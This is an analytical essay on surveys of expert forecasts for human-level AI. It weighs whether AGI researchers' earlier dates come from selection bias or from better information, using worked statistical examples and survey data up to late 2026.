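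This is better evidence against wishful thinking than the correlation in the MIRI data, because the sample is larger and the question more direct. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, though, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis may include too many variables for the size of the sample. They also surveyed researchers who had published at two major conferences, whereas many people in the MIRI collection had chosen to make public predictions. Wishful thinking could be common in that group even if it is rare among the surveyed researchers.

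The four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed do not show the pattern either. Attendees of two conferences on AGI had the earliest median date, 2040, and gave a 53 percent chance of a good outcome. Greek AI researchers and highly cited AI authors both had a median date of 2050 and gave about a 60 percent chance of a good outcome. The AGI attendees also gave the highest probability of an existential catastrophe, 24 percent, compared with 6 and 8 percent in those two groups. Four groups are too few to establish a trend, and group averages can hide individuals whose predictions were wishful, but the AGI attendees' early dates did not come from confidence that AI would go well.

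If people did expect AI sooner when they thought it would be good, wishful thinking would be only one possible explanation. A researcher who thinks current methods work well might conclude both that AI is close and that people will be able to control it. Ruling out wishful thinking also would not make early dates reliable. AI Impacts expects predictions to be roughly decades too early anyway, especially when they are voluntary statements or come from groups selected for optimism.

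## Does the gap between groups show selection or better information?

AI Impacts' view that forecasts are decades too early depends on why the groups disagree. The median date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. The AGI researchers' dates deserve more weight if they know something the others don't, but need adjusting if they joined the field because they were already optimistic. Grace thought there were perhaps too many plausible explanations to choose from.

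### The case for each explanation

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the case for selection by treating a person's forecast as the product of their knowledge of AI and other, fairly independent influences, such as general optimism or their understanding of the history of technology. Optimists are more likely to enter AI, and those most optimistic about general intelligence are more likely to go on to AGI. Selection would therefore produce the order found in the data, with AGI researchers' forecasts earliest, then other AI researchers', then outsiders'. This would happen even if everyone were reasonable and equally well informed, and Grace found it hard to imagine that selection explained none of the gap.

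Better information would also produce this order. Most AI researchers work on narrower problems and may rarely need to ask how close the field is to general intelligence. AGI researchers ask this all the time, so they may notice progress first. Other AI researchers would hear about it later, and the public last.

The futurists' predictions fit the selection explanation better than the information one. Futurists gave about the same dates as AGI researchers, although they had no obvious technical advantage over other AI researchers. But the futurist group was tiny and loosely defined.

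AGI researchers might also suffer from the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long one's own projects will take. Asking about past progress should reduce this error. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) describes an informal survey by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked about ten AI experts how far their subfields had moved towards human-level ability in 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5 and 10 percent, and AI Impacts takes the results to imply a wait of more than 200 years in most subfields. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked similar questions in a much larger 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median projection from past progress was 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about human-level AI. This suggests that the planning fallacy does not greatly shorten AI researchers' forecasts,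 though it could still affect AGI researchers more.

Wishful thinking is a further candidate, but the evidence on age and on hopes for AI gives it little support.

Grace considered whether the shape of each group's predictions could show which explanation was right. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same proportion, selection might leave mainly the more optimistic AI researchers, and expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. She concluded that the resulting predictions would look much alike in each case. For example, halving every wait turns 10 years into 5 and 120 years into 60, so the gap between groups is five years for the soonest predictions and sixty for the latest, which is roughly what AI Impacts found. But selection would produce the same pattern if optimism changes people's estimates by a percentage, and so could information that makes every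 remaining step look faster.

### How the same gap can arise in two ways

Even if optimists are only slightly more likely to enter AGI research, selection alone could make AGI researchers expect AI 18 years sooner than other researchers do. This would happen if researchers' estimates followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 years, and some trait, such as enthusiasm for technology, had a correlation of 0.31 with expecting AI sooner. The 10 percent of researchers who scored highest on this trait would enter AGI, and their work there would not change their estimates.

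The top 10 percent of a normal distribution lie on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The others lie 0.195 below it. The average shift in each group's estimates is therefore:

- AGI researchers: 1.755 × 0.31 × 30 = 16 years early
- everyone else: 0.195 × 0.31 × 30 = 2 years late

The trait accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in estimates, so the filter would be hard to notice. About one AGI researcher in four would still give a later date than the typical person outside the field. In AI Impacts' data, two of the 13 AGI researchers (about 15 percent) did, which is compatible with one in four in a group that small.

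Suppose instead that researchers enter AGI at random. Each starts out expecting AI in 2051, give or take 30 years. Their work gives them evidence that points to 2025, give or take 20 years. The standard way to combine the two estimates is to weight each by one over the square of its uncertainty, which puts 69 percent of the weight on the new evidence. Their forecast therefore moves 69 percent of the way from 2051 to 2025, to 2033. Other AI researchers never see the evidence and stay at 2051.

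Both examples end with medians 18 years apart, but the best estimate is the average over all researchers, about 2049, in the selection example and 2033 in the information example.

### How large the bias could be

AI Impacts opens its page on selection bias by stating that AI experts "probably systematically underestimate" the time to human-level AI, and that the bias appears to be decades. Further down, it says that the size of the bias is unclear and that the differences between groups do not strongly imply bias, because expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation. In its conclusion, it counts the large gap between AI and AGI researchers as a reason to believe in selection, but better information would also produce a large gap. That leaves the argument that optimists are more likely to join the field, which gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

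AI Impacts does offer a limit on the size. It argues that selection bias is probably at most as large as the gaps themselves: about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. The first gap can be written as a sum, where each term is the number of years by which it makes AGI researchers' dates earlier than other AI researchers' dates:

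18 years = selection + planning fallacy and wishful thinking + knowledge

The 18-year limit on the effect of selection assumes that no other factor makes AGI researchers' dates later. Knowledge could do so, for example if people who work on general intelligence discover obstacles that others overlook. If it made their dates 10 years later, selection and the other biases would have to add up to 28 years to produce an 18-year gap. AI Impacts acknowledges that "expertise could go either way", which removes the basis for the limit.

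In one survey, experts predicted later dates for human-level AI than outsiders did. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that Toby Walsh questioned two groups of experts and 548 readers of an article about a poker-playing AI. The experts' median dates were 2061 and 2065, while the readers' was 2039. Readers of such an article may have been unusually excited about AI, so the survey does not prove that expertise makes people cautious. But it does show that selection can affect outsiders too, in which case the gap between experts and outsiders is weak evidence of the experts' bias.

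AI Impacts also argues that most of the bias falls on the selected group, because it is much smaller. This follows if both groups come from one pool whose average is unbiased. In the selection example, 10 percent of people are 16 years early and 90 percent are 2 years late, so the errors cancel. If a third of researchers had entered AGI and the gap were still 18 years, the AGI researchers would be 12 years early and the others 6 years late. The argument depends on the sizes of the two fields, since the 13 and 16 people in the dataset are only those whose predictions someone recorded.

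AI Impacts points out that sorting people into groups biases an overall average only if some groups are over-represented. About 80 percent of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers. In the selection example, a sample of 13 AGI researchers and 16 others would have an average about 6 years too early. For the error to reach "decades", AI researchers as a whole would need a large additional bias, and the evidence for that is the comparison with six outsiders.

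### Who volunteers a prediction

A second kind of selection affects who speaks in public. AI Impacts (2015) gives several reasons why early predictions are more likely to be recorded. People tend to state views they think are surprising. Those who expect AI within a decade are more worried about it than those who expect it in a century, and publishers prefer alarming claims. The topic can also matter. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of this century, only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it.

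The way researchers collect statements can add to the problem. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original MIRI list recorded this as a prediction by Kurzweil and recorded nothing for Kapor. AI Impacts tried to remove this bias from its own version.

Survey respondents do not have to volunteer an opinion, so these effects should be weaker in surveys. AI Impacts compared several surveys with statements by similar people in the MIRI data. The table shows the four comparisons that gave a single number, including those using Kruel's interviews, a survey at a 2009 AGI conference, and Bainbridge's 2005 survey of contributors to technology reports.

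| Survey | Median in similar statements | Median in survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
| 2009 AGI conference | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

In three other comparisons, the survey median fell inside the range of the statements. AI Impacts says the overall difference is on the order of a decade on one page and less than a decade on another.

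These numbers are not robust. Kruel's interviews are in both datasets, so the first two rows partly compare the same people with themselves, which shrinks the differences. The last row depends on which median AI Impacts used for outsiders. With 2101, the figure from its group comparison, Bainbridge's respondents would be 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later. The minPY coding may also give the statements later dates than the speakers really expected.

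Volunteering does not seem to explain the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Among the people Kruel approached for interviews, the medians for the two groups were 31 years apart, compared with 18 in the full dataset. Public statements may even shrink the gap, because the AI researchers who speak up are the more optimistic ones. But Kruel did not draw a random sample. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Sotala noted that Kruel had chosen some people because they worked on AGI. Sotala also thought that people at AGI conferences were extremely self-selected.

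### What other surveys add

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) surveyed 35 people from a 2011 conference on the impacts of machine intelligence. They shared an interest in the subject but had different training, and 44 percent did related technical work. AI Impacts reports that computer scientists and other academics did not differ much in their views, though it did not look into the data further. If technical knowledge led to earlier predictions, the computer scientists should have given earlier dates than the others. Their similar views therefore favour selection, but only slightly, because about 15 technical respondents are too few to reveal a moderate difference.

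Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the AGI gap again in a larger survey from 2018. They invited randomly chosen attendees at two mainstream AI conferences and at a conference on human-level AI that included the annual AGI meeting, and received 164 complete responses. After adjusting for job, region and gender, they found that attendees of the human-level AI conference expected to wait about half as long as the others for a single system that could do 90 percent of the tasks people are paid to do.

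Better information does not easily explain the details. The published version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), reports that people at the different conferences had similar expectations for the coming decade and disagreed mainly about the more extreme scenarios. If AGI researchers had seen progress that others had missed, it should have affected their near-term forecasts too. AGI researchers also expected about half as long a wait as the others before a collection of specialised systems would do 90 percent of tasks, although they were not trying to build such a collection. This counts against the planning fallacy as well, and suggests that they were more optimistic about AI in general. They could still have had better ideas about the long run, which near-term forecasts would not reveal.

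The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, published in 2025, is the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents and a median date of 2047 for human-level AI. To reduce and measure response bias, the team paid participants, described the topic only vaguely in the invitation, and compared random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Most such characteristics had no significant association with predicted dates. Only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey.

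These checks cannot detect selection into the field, because everyone contacted was already an AI researcher. More direct evidence comes from time in the field, which had no significant effect on predicted dates. If people learned on the job that AI is near, those who had stayed longer should have given earlier dates. But the groups compared had only 36 to 65 people each, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest. A difference in background among people at the same conferences can therefore produce a gap more than half as large as the AGI gap, with no obvious difference in knowledge of AI.

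The strongest evidence that better information explains the gap comes from forecasters chosen for their accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced regular surveys of experts (including computer scientists and economists), the general public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median member of each group thought 80 percent likely. If optimism had drawn the experts to AI and biased their dates, the superforecasters should have given later dates.

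The superforecasters have also moved towards the experts. When asked in summer 2025 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale, they averaged 0.36 points below the experts. Nine months later, among people who answered both times, the difference was 0.17. Both groups' averages had risen, while the public's had barely changed. The narrowing gap matches what Grace described under the expertise explanation, where insiders see something first and others catch up. But the experts on this panel are a broad group, so the result is weak evidence about AGI researchers. The superforecasters may also have deferred to the experts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, warns that skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry over to distant and radically new ones.

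People with a strong interest in AGI still give much earlier dates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk. Their median date for AI that could do more than 90 percent of jobs was 2033, 17 years before the expert panel's. The definitions differ, but several respondents said that including physical work made their dates later, so a definition limited to office work might have widened the gap. One commenter on the survey pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Some attendees may also have known more than the panel about unreleased models, so this gap, like the one from 2015, could reflect either selection or better information.

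### How 2033 and 2051 look in late 2026

Both medians are still in the future, but AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public to predict the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. The experts did not expect 8-hour tasks at that success rate until 2030. By December 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

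Forecasts for mathematics were further off. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which implied that AI would not solve such a problem until the 2040s at the earliest. AI has already solved several famous open problems, though the survey's milestone required AI to do this without further human input.

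So 2033 now looks more plausible than 2051, at least for work done on a computer. Physical work may take longer, and several of the AI safety leaders expected robots to be the limiting factor.

If human-level AI arrived near 2033, AGI researchers would have been closer to the truth, but this would not show that they had known more. In the selection example, they give early dates regardless of when human-level AI will arrive, so they look right whenever progress is fast. Their 13 predictions also don't provide 13 independent tests, because human-level AI arrives only once.

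The two worked examples show roughly how strongly an early arrival would support the information explanation. In the information example, AGI researchers' evidence gives them a best estimate of 2033 with an uncertainty of about 17 years, so AI has about a 24 percent chance of arriving within five years of 2033. In the selection example, the best estimate is 2049 with an uncertainty of 30 years, and the chance of arrival in the same window is about 11 percent. An arrival in that window would therefore only about double the odds that the gap came from information. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would end up about two-thirds confident that AGI researchers had known more.
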